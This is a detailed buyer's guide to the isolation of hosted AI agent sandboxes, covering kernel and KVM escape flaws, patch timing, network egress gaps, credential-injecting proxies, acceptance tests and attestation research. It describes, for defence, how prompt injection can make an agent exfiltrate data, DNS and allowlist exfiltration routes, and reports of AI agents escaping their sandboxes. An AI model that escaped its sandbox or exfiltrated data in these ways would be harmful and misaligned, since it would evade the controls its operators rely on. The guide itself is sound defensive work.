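In a bulletin dated 6 May, AWS (2026) said the Copy.fail flaw affected only the services it listed. A week later, AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) gave dates for fixing each one. AWS planned to fix one version of Fargate, its service for running containers without managing servers, by 15 May and another by 19 May, at least 16 days after the flaw was announced. Neither Lambda nor AgentCore is on the list, so AWS evidently considered them unaffected.

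Fragnesia, a related kernel flaw, shows the same split between engines. Google Cloud told customers that it affected ordinary clusters on Ubuntu machines but not clusters using GKE Sandbox. But Google Cloud lists every GKE configuration as affected by a separate set of flaws in containerd, which launches the containers, because containerd does some of its work on the host before gVisor starts. One of those flaws let an attacker read files on the host through a command for viewing logs. A customer who checked only gVisor's record would have missed it.

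### Then it was the microVMs' turn

Copy Fail strengthened the case for using virtual machines, but the kernel flaws that followed did not, because they affected the host code that microVMs depend on.

| Flaw | Made public | Where it is | Sandboxes at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 | 6 July 2026 | KVM on Intel and AMD processors | Virtual machines that can start their own virtual machines |
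| Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 | 6 August 2026 | KVM on Intel and AMD processors | The same |
| PwnEscape, CVE-2026-99999 | Used against Firecracker in November 2026 | The kernel's network code | Firecracker microVMs, and containers too |

Whether Januscape and Zapscape threaten a sandbox depends largely on whether nested virtualization is on. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) reports that Januscape affects every Ubuntu release, but only where nested virtualization is in use. Modal turns it off by default for its virtual machines, but arrakis leaves it on.

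Januscape showed the same gap between fix and installation. Linux developers released the fix on 4 July, two days before the announcement, which came with a working exploit. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned users of that cloud platform that every version of its operating system, Talos Linux, was still vulnerable because no Talos release included the fix yet.

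The fix for Zapscape was public for 16 days before the announcement. An attacker needs administrator rights in the guest, which many sandboxes grant freely. According to The Hacker News (2026), the published exploit runs commands on the host as administrator, but its author, Hyunwoo Kim, says it would need adapting to work in a real cloud. Google Cloud (2026) told customers it had seen no attacks and was patching as a precaution.

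According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), Vercel's chief executive confirmed in October that a researcher had found a previously unknown flaw in KVM by attacking the company's sandbox product for its bug bounty. The researcher, Paulos Yibelo, said the flaw let an attacker in the guest take full control of the host. The reported reward was $50,000, fifty times Daytona's maximum. Vercel's announcement didn't include a CVE number, so it is unclear whether the flaw is one of those in the table.

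The November case matters most to E2B's and Vercel's customers. OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026), a Russian news item of 8 November, reports a demonstration in which an attacker used PwnEscape to escape a Firecracker virtual machine and run code as administrator on the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* also describes the cause as a bug in the host's kernel. This demonstration goes well beyond the three engine flaws from earlier in the year, which came without a complete exploit.

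It also undermines part of E2B's argument about Copy Fail. Srnka writes that an attacker with a kernel exploit would need "a Firecracker escape on top of the kernel bug". That is true of a bug in the guest's kernel, but PwnEscape escaped through a bug in the host's kernel, presumably because the host handles the guest's network traffic. MicroVMs still protect tenants from many more kernel flaws than containers do, but Srnka's first question, about patching every host kernel, applies to E2B too.

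Attackers also need less time than they used to. Researchers now measure how well AI models exploit weaknesses planted in containers. Dinaburg (2026) reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that one model escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times, at first using flaws that others had already disclosed.

### Sandboxes that outlive the patch

An operator normally has to restart a host to patch its kernel, which stops everything running on it. When Penn State University's computing centre found that its research cluster was vulnerable to Copy Fail, it did an emergency restart that killed every running job, according to Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026). If the vulnerable code is a separate module, an operator can block it without a restart, as Daytona did on its hosts, but not every flaw allows this.

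A provider can patch a flaw without interrupting customers' work by starting new sandboxes on patched hosts and letting the old ones finish. How long that takes depends on the longest run the provider permits. E2B's limit is 24 hours, so the last old sandbox should be gone within a day of the switch. If sandboxes can run for weeks, the provider has to interrupt them, move them or leave them exposed to the flaw.

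For the Copy Fail kernel flaw, for example, AWS automatically provided the fixed kernel to customers who created or restarted notebooks on SageMaker, its machine learning service, after 15 May. It told other customers to restart theirs and promised that, once fixes were available, it would start patching notebooks that were still running.

Paused sandboxes are easier to overlook, because the saved memory of a microVM includes its guest kernel. A sandbox that the data-analysis company paused in March still runs the March kernel when it resumes in December, even on a fully patched host. If a product starts new sandboxes from a saved snapshot, a sandbox created this morning may also run an old kernel, from when the snapshot was last built. An old guest kernel mainly endangers what is inside that sandbox, but attackers trying to reach the host usually start by taking over the guest kernel.

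### What to ask the provider

1. Which engine and host kernel do you run for our class of sandbox, and do they include the fixes for CVE-2026-5747, CVE-2026-45782 or whichever recent flaws apply to that engine?
2. Who decides when to change the engine version, and how many times did you change it in the past year?
3. How many days do you allow yourselves to fix a flaw that could cross between tenants? The answer should specify whether the clock starts when the fix becomes public or at the announcement, and whether it stops only when the last host is patched. Daytona says its October whitepaper covers its deadlines, so its customers can start there.
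4. What do you do if a flaw is public and no patch exists yet? Blocking the vulnerable feature and pausing signups are both reasonable answers.
5. What happens to running sandboxes when you patch a host, and what is the longest that one could stay on the old version?
6. When we resume a paused sandbox or start one from a snapshot, which guest kernel and engine version does it use? If the old kernel comes back, do you rebuild the snapshot or do we?
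7. Will you notify us if a flaw was reachable from our sandboxes, even if you find no sign of an attack? Ask whether the notice arrives by email or only appears on a web page, and whether the customer has to subscribe.
8. On what date did you patch your last host against PwnEscape? If the provider says it wasn't affected, ask why.

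## Test the limits on network access and credentials

A microVM limits what code can do to the host. Even when fully patched, it doesn't stop a program from uploading a customer list over an open network connection. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, gives the example of a prompt injection hidden in a code repository. The agent's program uploads private data while the microVM works as designed. Tuttle writes for Vercel, which includes a firewall with its sandboxes, but the point applies to every provider.

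### Why so many findings concern the network

Most published findings against hosted sandboxes concern egress, the traffic that leaves a sandbox. One exception is the KVM flaw that a researcher found through Vercel's bug bounty. One likely reason for the focus on egress is that a network rule needs exceptions to be useful. An agent may have to install packages, call a model and fetch a repository, and an attacker can try to misuse each permitted connection. Tuttle lists several routes found by recent research: name lookups that still worked in a supposedly disconnected sandbox, an empty list of approved hosts that let everything through, a hostname that two components interpreted differently, and a trusted package service that relayed data.

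Network limits are also easier to test than microVM isolation. Anyone with an account and a web server can check whether a sandbox reaches a forbidden address, but few people have the skill to escape from a microVM. The number of findings about each therefore partly reflects how much people have tested it.

Vercel says isolation holds only if both the microVM and the network controls hold. Vercel's two-week contest in August 2026 offered rewards for breaking either one, according to The Stack.

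### What a sandbox can reach by default

| Product | Outbound access with no settings changed | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Daytona, Tiers 1 and 2 | A long list of "essential services" | Customers can't change it for a sandbox |
| Daytona, Tiers 3 and 4 | Open | `networkBlockAll` |
| E2B | Open | `allowInternetAccess` set to false |
| Modal | Any public IP address | `block_network=True` |
| Vercel Sandbox | Open | `deny-all`, which also stops name lookups |
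| AgentCore Code Interpreter, Sandbox mode | Amazon's S3 storage | VPC mode with a DNS firewall gives the customer control |
| Google Cloud Run sandboxes | None | Already closed |

Modal's default network access is the easiest of these to get wrong. Modal's reference documentation, *Networking and security*, says that a sandbox can connect to any public IP address by default. Modal's marketing article *How to Run Untrusted Code Safely in Production with AI Sandboxes* states that "Sandboxes start with no network access". In context this reads as general advice about how sandboxes should work, but a buyer could easily take it as a description of Modal's own. The reference page also calls sandboxes "secure-by-default", by which Modal means that they accept no incoming connections and can't use the customer's other Modal resources.

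Modal customers can block all outbound traffic or limit it to approved IP ranges or domain names. The domain option is still in beta. If a customer sets both lists, Modal permits traffic that matches either one, so adding an IP list alongside a domain list allows more traffic.

According to Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)*, sandboxes on the two lower tiers can still reach essential services, which include package registries as well as GitHub, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud storage, Box, Telegram and WhatsApp. An attacker can open an account at any of the services named here and receive files sent from a restricted sandbox.

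Daytona says the list leaves out shared hosting domains where anyone can deploy a service, but the list on the same page includes every address under `herokuapp.com`, where customers of the hosting company Heroku run their own applications. The live list is in a public repository, so a customer can check whether that entry is still there.

Customers on the lower tiers apparently can't tighten the rule either, because Daytona returns an error if they try to change a running sandbox's network policy. A small company that wants no network access may have to reach Tier 3 first. At Tier 3 and above, an approved list blocks even GitHub and the package registries unless the customer adds them.

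E2B lets customers allow or deny addresses for each sandbox, but an allowed address stays open even if it's also on the deny list. Approving any domain name also opens 8.8.8.8, Google's public server for domain name lookups (DNS), to all traffic, and adding that address to the deny list doesn't close it. A customer who approves only `api.example.com` therefore leaves DNS lookups on, and these can carry data out, as BeyondTrust's researchers showed on AgentCore. E2B's remedy is to set an empty list of DNS servers and write the few addresses the code needs into a file in the sandbox.

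Dreadnode adds that E2B's network edge stops hosted sandboxes from reaching private address ranges, including the one cloud providers usually use to give a machine its credentials. The block protects internal systems but doesn't restrict access to public destinations.

### An approved name can open more than one site

A sandbox restricted to a list of approved domains may still be able to reach other sites. When a client opens an encrypted connection, it normally sends the hostname it wants unencrypted. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that for an ordinary approved domain, the firewall reads this name and passes the connection on without decrypting it. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines, so a request that announces an approved name may sometimes reach a different site. Many hosts reject requests when the announced name doesn't match the site requested, but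 Vercel's firewall doesn't by default. Modal also checks only the announced name, and E2B gives a similar warning about shared hosting and storage.

Daytona decrypts traffic to approved hosts and checks the host that each request names. This stricter check works only if the sandbox trusts Daytona's certificate. Vercel customers can get something similar for a domain by adding a rule that rewrites the hostname inside each request, which makes the firewall decrypt traffic to that domain.

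If a Vercel customer approves IP address ranges but no domains, code in the sandbox can still look up any domain name on the internet, even if the ranges cover only a private network. The customer would have to add domain rules to limit the lookups.

### Vercel's allowlist and the AIR finding

On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that data could leave the sandbox through an approved server and reach an attacker. The traffic looked normal because the sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly.

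AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had told AIR it needed time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. Hoffman said the flaw appeared to be longstanding. If so, it was presumably there in August when Vercel invited hackers to defeat the firewall.

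Vercel had not released a fix when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. A customer with confidential data in Vercel sandboxes should ask whether it has released one since, and treat the allowlist as incomplete protection until Vercel confirms the fix in writing.

`deny-all` should be safer than any allowlist because it leaves no approved server for data to pass through. The data-analysis company from the earlier example could leave the network open while it installs Python packages, then switch to `deny-all` before loading Alice's spreadsheet. It can still get the results through the provider's API. Vercel, E2B and Modal let customers change network rules on a running sandbox, as does Daytona on Tiers 3 and 4.

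### AgentCore's Sandbox mode

AWS originally promised that the Sandbox mode of its AgentCore Code Interpreter gave "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026) reported a flaw in that mode's name lookups to AWS on 1 September 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported it separately on 17 November.

AWS took seven and a half months to close it:

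| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2025 | AWS reproduces BeyondTrust's first report |
| 1 November | AWS installs a fix, which it later withdraws |
| 23 December | AWS decides to change its documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its research |
| 15 April | AWS closes the channel |

AWS gave the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 gift card. It said publicly that its services were operating as expected and that Sandbox mode needed name lookups to reach S3. AWS's statement implies that the error was in the promise rather than the product, but customers who had relied on the promise were still exposed. AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode as providing "limited external network access", which is much more accurate.

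An outside test suggests the fix works. On 26 April, Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, ran the same script in each of the interpreter's three network modes. In Sandbox mode, the code could no longer look up outside domain names and could connect only to S3. In Public mode, it had full internet access.

For complete isolation, AWS recommends VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to the customer's own private network on AWS. Gebala's network had no route to the internet, but code in it could still look up `google.com`. Gebala didn't try to send data out through DNS lookups. After Gebala added a DNS firewall that allowed only Amazon's names, the outside lookup failed.

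AWS's compliance check *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* can mislead customers because it tests only the network mode. It flags custom interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode, so Gebala's first VPC setup would presumably have passed even though its lookups were open.

Sandbox mode isn't completely closed either, because code running in it can reach S3. Attackers can rent S3 storage too, so customers still have to limit what the interpreter's cloud role can read and write.

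### How to keep a credential out of the sandbox

Agents often need a password or API key. Dreadnode warns that any process in a sandbox can read the secrets placed there and send them anywhere the network allows. Several providers now let code use a key without holding it.

Suppose the data-analysis company's agent needs a key for a currency service at `api.example.com`. On Daytona, the exchange works roughly like this:

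1. The company stores the real key with Daytona and lists `api.example.com` as the only host that may receive it.
2. Daytona starts the sandbox with a meaningless placeholder where the key would normally be.
3. The agent's code puts the placeholder in a request to the currency service, as if it were the key.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox intercepts the request. To read encrypted traffic, it presents its own certificate, which Daytona has set the sandbox to trust.
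5. The proxy checks the destination. If the host is on the list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on over a new encrypted connection.
6. The currency service's answer goes back to the code.

If the code sends the placeholder to another server, that server receives a useless string.

Vercel doesn't need a placeholder, because its firewall adds the key to matching requests. It has offered this on its free plan since 5 August (Tuttle, 2026). E2B has a similar feature in public beta. Cloudflare customers can replace a key without restarting anything, because the next request uses the new one. Cloudflare also creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key outside the sandbox, so code in one sandbox can't use it to impersonate websites to another (Cloudflare, 2026).

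All this prevents theft of the key. Malicious code can upload every file and environment variable in the sandbox without getting the key, and a saved snapshot of the sandbox's memory shouldn't contain it either. An attacker therefore can't keep using the key after the sandbox stops.

Having a proxy attach credentials to requests doesn't prevent misuse while the sandbox runs. If the proxy adds a GitHub key to every request to GitHub, malicious code can send requests to delete a repository or publish private files, and the proxy will authorize them. The customer should give the key as few rights as possible. On Vercel, the customer can also limit the key to certain paths and types of request. Requests outside those limits still reach the host, without the key, unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects them.

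Overly broad host lists can also expose the key. E2B accepts a rule for `*.com` but warns that the key would then go to every matching site the sandbox contacts. Even a correctly approved host could expose the key through a debugging page that repeats each request's headers, unless the proxy removes the key from the reply.

Protecting keys doesn't protect other data. One of Vercel's examples inserts keys into requests to two services and leaves every other destination open. Code in that sandbox can still upload a customer's spreadsheet anywhere, even though it can't steal the keys.

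This method doesn't work for some credentials. E2B inserts keys only into HTTPS requests, and Vercel can't insert them into connections to Postgres, a widely used database. An agent that needs a Postgres password on Vercel would have to hold it in the sandbox, so it's safer for the customer's own server to run the query and pass in the result. Modal's networking page doesn't describe a built-in way to insert keys. Modal has an experimental option that routes HTTPS traffic through a helper container, where a customer could presumably add keys, but the sandbox's list of approved IP ranges then stops applying to that traffic.

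The proxy's certificate can also break programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates, as Python's Requests library and Node.js may do on E2B. The right fix is to add the provider's certificate to the program's list. Switching off certificate checks would also stop the error, but it would let an impostor read the traffic.

### A short acceptance test

A customer can check most of these limits in an afternoon with its own servers, after getting whatever permission the provider requires. The data-analysis company needs three small web servers that log every request, preferably on separate machines:

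- `keys.example.com`, which the sandbox may contact and which may receive a dummy key
- `plain.example.com`, which the sandbox may contact but which may not receive the key
- `closed.example.com`, which the sandbox may not contact

The company also needs a domain whose name server it runs, so that it can see DNS lookups. All the data should be fake, and the sandbox should have exactly the settings that the company's application uses.

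| From inside the sandbox | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Request a page from `keys` and `plain` | Both servers log the request |
| Request a page from `closed` by name, by IP address and on an unusual port | `closed` logs nothing |
| Look up a name never used before in the company's own domain, which isn't on the approved list | The name server logs nothing |
| Send a request with the placeholder to `keys` and `plain` | `keys` receives the dummy key, and `plain` doesn't |
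| Stop the company's own proxy, if it uses one, and request `plain` again | The request fails, and `plain` logs nothing |
| Start a web server in one sandbox and try to open it from another | It fails, unless the company linked the sandboxes or published the server |
| Block all traffic during a long download from `plain` | The download stops |

The company should also run the lookup and the requests that should be blocked once with the network fully open. If the servers still log nothing, the test is broken, and passing it doesn't show that the limits work. Gebala's before-and-after comparison is convincing for the same reason.

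The servers' logs are better evidence than test results from inside the sandbox. On E2B, a forbidden connection can appear to succeed from inside because the firewall accepts it before checking whether to forward it. A tester who checks only whether the connection opened would wrongly report a leak.

The lookup test will probably fail on E2B if the company has approved any domain and kept the default DNS setting. This behaviour is documented, but the company still has to decide whether to accept it.

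The proxy test matters because code in the sandbox can bypass some proxies. Daytona can route traffic through a customer's own proxy, but it does so by setting variables in the sandbox, and a program that ignores them bypasses the proxy. Customers should repeat the test with such a program and, as Daytona recommends, also set a list of approved domains. E2B promises that traffic stops if the customer's proxy is unreachable, but this option is in private beta. Customers can't switch off a provider's own proxy, so they have to ask the provider what happens when it fails.

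To test whether one sandbox can reach another, the company should try to connect from the second sandbox to the first at its private address and, if it has one, its public address. Daytona requires a token for public addresses unless the customer waives it, and Modal accepts no incoming connections by default. E2B normally accepts connections to the public address unless the customer has required a token. The company could repeat the test from a second account, since the provider may apply different rules to connections between accounts than to those within one.

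Rules can also disappear after a successful test. Changing the network settings on a running E2B sandbox replaces all the old settings, so an update that adds one host and omits the existing rules can clear the deny list. The customer should rerun the test after any such change and after resuming a paused sandbox.

The sandbox in AIR's finding would have passed this test, because it contacted only a server the customer had approved. For confidential data, the company should also ask what else each approved server can contact, and remove from the approved list any server the task doesn't need.

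## Get more control or stronger proof

The acceptance test works because the company owns the servers that the sandbox tries to reach, but the provider owns the sandbox's host, so the company can't inspect it the same way. A customer who needs more than the provider's word about that host can run some of the machines itself or ask for evidence that the provider couldn't have faked.

### Who runs the machines

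| Arrangement | Who else may use the host | Who patches it | What the provider can still see | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service | Other tenants | The provider | Potentially everything in the sandbox | Readings from inside, and network limits |
| Dedicated machines | Nobody, if the contract rules out other tenants | The provider | The same as on the shared service | Also whether a sandbox from a second account ever runs there |
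| Bring your own cloud, at E2B | No other E2B customer | Presumably E2B, which operates the cluster | Usage figures and API requests, plus whatever its operators can open | Also the machine type, outgoing traffic and, with access to the host, its settings |
| Customer-run machines, at Daytona | No other Daytona customer | The customer | Health reports and API requests | Also the engine and the host kernel |
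| Self-hosting | Only people the customer lets in | The customer | Nothing, unless the software reports back | Everything, including the control plane |

In any of these arrangements, the host may itself be a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider such as AWS. Other cloud customers may then share the same physical server, and the cloud provider has to isolate them from the host.

### E2B in the customer's own account

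E2B offers bring your own cloud (BYOC) on its Enterprise plans, which lets customers run the sandboxes in their own private network on AWS or Google Cloud. E2B promises that sandbox traffic, snapshots, logs and template source files never reach its own cloud.

E2B gives two slightly different accounts of what data does reach its servers. On its security page, E2B mentions only anonymized figures for the cluster's processor and memory use. On its page for large customers, it adds control-plane API traffic, which makes sense because the control plane has to receive each request for a new sandbox. If the data-analysis company puts a database password into such a request as an environment variable, the password presumably passes through E2B's servers.

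Both descriptions cover where data goes, but E2B's access to the machines matters too. E2B provisions, monitors and operates the cluster, so it needs rights in the customer's cloud account, and these may let its staff read the sandboxes' memory. The customer should check exactly what the role granted to E2B permits and ask whether E2B's staff can log in to the hosts. The cloud provider's audit log will record requests such as copying a disk, but normally not the commands an administrator types on a machine.

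In return, the customer can find out things that E2B doesn't publish about its hosted service. The cloud console lists the machine type, which shows whether the processor is one of the old Intel models that L1TF Reloaded affects. Network logs show how much data the cluster sends to E2B. The data is encrypted, but gigabytes of it would suggest that the cluster is sending more than usage figures.

A customer with administrator access to a host can also read settings that code inside a microVM can't see:

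| Command on the host | What it answers |
|---|---|
| `uname -r` | Which kernel the host runs, and so which fixes to ask about |
| `cat /sys/devices/system/cpu/smt/active` | Whether the second thread on each core is on (1) or off (0) |
| `cat /sys/kernel/mm/ksm/run` | Whether Linux is merging identical memory pages (1) |
| `grep . /sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities/*` | Which processor flaws the kernel knows about, and its defence against each |
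| `ps -ef` | How E2B's software started Firecracker, including any `--enable-pci` |

If the host is a rented virtual machine, the processor readings reflect what the cloud provider exposes to that machine, which may not match the hardware. E2B's ban on testing its services may also cover its software running in the customer's account, so the contract should permit these checks.

### Daytona on machines the customer runs

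Daytona manages the runners, the machines that host sandboxes, in its shared and dedicated regions. With *Customer Managed Compute*, a customer can instead create a custom region and supply its own runners, which it is then responsible for operating. Daytona's control plane still assigns each sandbox to a runner.

The customer installs the runner by downloading a script from Daytona and running it as administrator. This gives full control of the machine to software that the customer may not be able to read, because Daytona made its production code private in June. It's sensible to use machines dedicated to the runner.

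This arrangement lets a customer answer a question that Daytona's other documentation leaves open. As of May 2026, the installer's default container runtime was `sysbox-runc`, which matches Daytona's statement that it uses Sysbox. On its own runner, the customer can run `docker inspect` on a sandbox's container and check the `Runtime` and `Privileged` fields. If `Privileged` is `true`, the customer has the problem that Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in the open-source version. The result applies only to the customer's runners, though Daytona would need to explain why if its own were different.

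Some defaults in Daytona's sample AWS configuration need attention. It starts a `t3.medium`, a burstable machine that may share a processor core with other AWS customers, and installs runner version 0.125.0-rc1, a release candidate, unless the customer names another version. The instructions cover containers but don't mention virtual machine sandboxes, so a customer who wants those should ask whether a custom region can run them.

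Daytona also keeps a username and password for the customer's snapshot manager, if there is one. The snapshot manager is the server that stores sandbox templates, so templates shouldn't contain secrets.

### Self-hosting, and what moving the machines doesn't fix

A company that installs E2B's open-source software runs the control plane as well, so no provider needs access. The company is also responsible for patching, and the default engine version in self-hosted products can stay vulnerable for months. Daytona's public code is a poor choice for a new installation because Daytona no longer maintains it. E2B is developing a private-cloud version for networks with no outside connection, but customers can't buy it yet.

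Moving the sandboxes into the data-analysis company's own account removes other companies from the host, but Alice and Bob are still on it. If the company's application gives Bob the wrong sandbox, or its cloud role can read every user's folder, the leak happens just as it would have at E2B. A stolen API key still works, and with BYOC an attacker who took over E2B's control plane could presumably start or open sandboxes in the customer's cluster.

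Moving from E2B's hosted service to BYOC can make a microVM escape more dangerous for the customer, because the escaped code reaches a machine in the customer's own cloud account instead of one that belongs to E2B. That machine may be one network hop from the production database. The customer should therefore run the cluster in a separate cloud account with no route to anything valuable.

### How attestation works

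A customer who stays on someone else's machines can, in principle, check what software a machine started with by requesting an attestation, which is a statement signed by a key in the hardware. Attestation usually comes with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the host.

The exchange between the customer's checking program, the verifier, and the machine goes like this:

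1. The verifier picks a fresh random value and sends it to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine passes the value to the processor or its trusted firmware.
3. The firmware produces a report with the random value and a measurement, which is a hash of the software the machine started with. A hash is a short value that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the input. A key that the host can't use signs the report.
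4. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker.
5. It compares the random value with the one it sent, to make sure the report is new.
6. It compares the measurement with the value it expects.

In a small example, the data-analysis company builds its own sandbox image and calculates that the measurement should be `91c4`. Before it sends Alice's spreadsheet, its verifier sends the random value `7f3a`. Four different replies might come back:

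| Signature | Random value | Measurement | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | `7f3a` | `91c4` | Sends the spreadsheet |
| Valid | `20be` | `91c4` | Refuses, because somebody has replayed an old report |
| Valid | `7f3a` | `d805` | Refuses, because the machine started with different software |
| Invalid | `7f3a` | `91c4` | Refuses, because anyone could have written those values |

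Real values are much longer because four hexadecimal digits allow only 65,536 random values. A dishonest host that had saved reports for 1,000 of them would have a matching report about 1.5% of the time.

A dishonest host could also forward the question to a genuine machine elsewhere and return its answer. To prevent this, the virtual machine creates a key pair when it starts and includes a hash of the public key in the report. The company encrypts the spreadsheet with that public key, so only the machine that produced the report can read it.

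If the company built the image itself, the expected measurement `91c4` stands for software it can examine. If it copied the value from the provider's website, a match shows only that the provider is running the software it claims to run, and the company still has to find out what that software does. Every update also changes the measurement, so a verifier that still accepts an old value would accept a machine that started with the old version and its flaws.

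### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves which software started, but not that the software is free of flaws. If an attacker exploits a flaw an hour later, the measurement doesn't change, because it was taken at startup.

The measurement may also cover less than a customer assumes. On Arm's confidential virtual machines, it can cover only the kernel and its startup options. Someone could then replace the Python installation on the disk without changing the measurement, unless the kernel checks the disk.

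A report about one virtual machine also doesn't show whether other tenants share its host. To prove that none do, the provider would have to attest the host, and the host's measured software would have to prevent other tenants' sandboxes from starting. The customer would need to read that software to confirm that it does.

Confidential virtual machines reduce the risk from other tenants. An ordinary microVM protects the host from the code inside it, but a tenant who escapes to the host can usually read the memory of the other tenants there. If a customer's sandbox is a confidential virtual machine, the processor should block that read even when the host is compromised. However, the Mior and Skyfall attacks let a malicious host read protected memory on AMD processors. The protection therefore depends on the security of the chip, and side channels mostly remain.

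### Omega and the cost of one confidential machine per agent

Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine is the simplest design, but *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) found that it performed poorly on AMD hardware. Each machine took about 18 seconds to start, whereas LogRocket ran its first command on E2B in 0.7 seconds. A host could hold only about 500 of these machines, and they completed 28% fewer random disk reads per second than ordinary virtual machines.

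The researchers also simulated twelve hours of traffic with 10,000 agents and a million prompts. With one confidential machine per agent, the median scheduling delay was 1.8 seconds, about twice the delay with containers. The 99th-percentile delay was 38 seconds, more than twenty times that with containers.

Omega puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine. AMD's processors allow several privilege levels inside such a machine. Omega uses the highest level for a small trusted monitor and the next for the software that manages agents and enforces rules. The agents run below both. Omega measures the shared platform once and reuses the result, so a new agent's report only has to cover the parts that differ. Its developers report that Omega runs as fast as a deployment without confidential hardware and passes messages between agents more than ten times faster than separate machines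 do.

Bodea and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the cloud's software stack, from the hypervisor to the network and storage. They exclude physical attacks, side channels and attempts to shut the service down. They also assume that a component that passed its measurement will keep behaving as expected. A prompt injection can change what an agent does without changing its program, so Omega needs its separate rules about which tools and data an agent may use.

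Shared tenancy is also a problem in Omega, because all its agents run at the same privilege level and Omega's own software has to keep them apart. A user who checks the attestation can confirm that Omega started, but still has to trust its code to keep the agents separate.

### Airlock and the agent that takes over its machine

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a worse situation, in which the agent has already taken over its whole virtual machine, including the kernel, and the host may be helping the agent. The paper is partly a response to OpenAI's reports of agents that escaped their sandboxes during training.

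Airlock gives each agent two confidential virtual machines. The agent runs in the first, and the second holds the credentials, the network and file rules, and the log. Every file or network request from the agent must go through the second machine. Attestation lets the user check both machines and the link between them before handing over any credentials.

Airlock would improve on the network limits that hosted sandboxes offer today because customers could verify the software that enforces the rules, and neither the agent nor the host could then change those rules. E2B and Vercel customers have to trust that the provider's firewall is running and has the right rules.

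In the tests, the design reduced the performance of file access and small network messages by less than 15%, but it cut network throughput by 51% to 70%. The baseline was a connection inside a single virtual machine, which is much faster than most internet connections, so the effect on an ordinary download may be small. Abdollahi and colleagues think the loss matters little for typical agent tasks.

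Those figures are also approximate, because the researchers measured Airlock on a development board that imitates the overhead of Arm's confidential computing system. Airlock needs changes to that system's firmware, and moving it to AMD or Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation. Even a finished version wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a service it has permission to contact. The researchers reduce the hidden channels between agent and host but don't claim to close them all.

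### Whether customers can buy attestation today

Hosted sandboxes don't seem to offer attestation yet. E2B's fairly detailed list of security controls for large customers doesn't include it, either for its cloud or for BYOC. Daytona's instructions for customer-run machines don't mention it. A smaller seller may well offer it, and a larger one could add it at any time, so a buyer should ask.

Customers can check for attestation by asking whether they can send the provider a random value and get back a hardware-signed report that contains it. A provider that sends a PDF instead doesn't offer attestation. If the answer is yes, the next questions are whether the report covers the sandbox or the host, and how the customer can calculate the expected measurement independently.

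A determined customer can build something similar by running its own sandboxes inside a confidential virtual machine that supports attestation, which AWS, Google and Microsoft rent out. These machines generally can't run other virtual machines inside them, so the customer would probably have to separate its users with gVisor or containers.

### Plimsoll reports the boundary of each run

Some newer tools offer weaker evidence that is much easier to get. One is Plimsoll, an open-source service for running agents' code. Its developer, plimsollmark, says it "reports the isolation boundary each run executed behind" (*plimsoll*).

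The report is one of four labels, from weakest to strongest: process, container, kernel or vm. A customer can also set the weakest boundary it will accept. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes technical notes, tested this by asking for a virtual machine from a part of Plimsoll that isolates code only within a process. Plimsoll rejected the request in under a millisecond and marked the error to show no code had run. An error without that mark may mean the code had already started, so a program that retries automatically could, for instance, send the same payment twice.

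The minimum setting would be useful on hosted platforms too. On Daytona, a developer who types `daytona-small` instead of `daytona-vm-small` gets a container without any warning. With a minimum of "vm", the request would fail on the first try. It would also protect Modal customers if the default engine changed.

Plimsoll's labels come from configuration and startup checks, so they are much weaker evidence than an attestation. They also don't cover patches or the network, so a Firecracker host with last year's kernel would get the same "vm" label as one with a current kernel. The idea is better than the current product, which, as Foma points out, has a single author, no outside users and no audit.

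### Tracekit Box signs what leaves

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that keeps evidence of everything that crosses a sandbox's boundary. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The agent can reach the outside only through a few host channels, which handle commands, network connections, secrets, model calls and changes to project files.

For an outgoing connection, the steps are roughly these:

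1. Code in the microVM asks a proxy on the host for a connection to a named server.
2. The proxy refuses private addresses and the addresses where clouds hand out credentials, even if the customer has approved them.
3. A separate program, the signer, decides whether to allow the connection and signs a record of the decision. Code in the microVM can't reach the signer.
4. If the server isn't on the approved list, the connection also waits up to two minutes for a person to allow it.
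5. The proxy connects to the address it has checked.

The host does all DNS lookups, so the DNS channel that BeyondTrust found in AgentCore doesn't exist here. At the end of a run, the operator can export the whole record as one file. Each entry depends on the one before it, so anyone with the file can detect a later change. The demonstration run in the project's repository produced 102 signed entries.

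Ghosh acknowledges that the record doesn't include what the agent does inside the microVM, and that nobody judges what the agent sends to an approved server. If an approved server passed that data on to someone else, the record would show only a permitted connection, much as in AIR's attack on Vercel's filter. The first version also runs Firecracker without its jailer and keeps the signer on the same machine as the sandbox.

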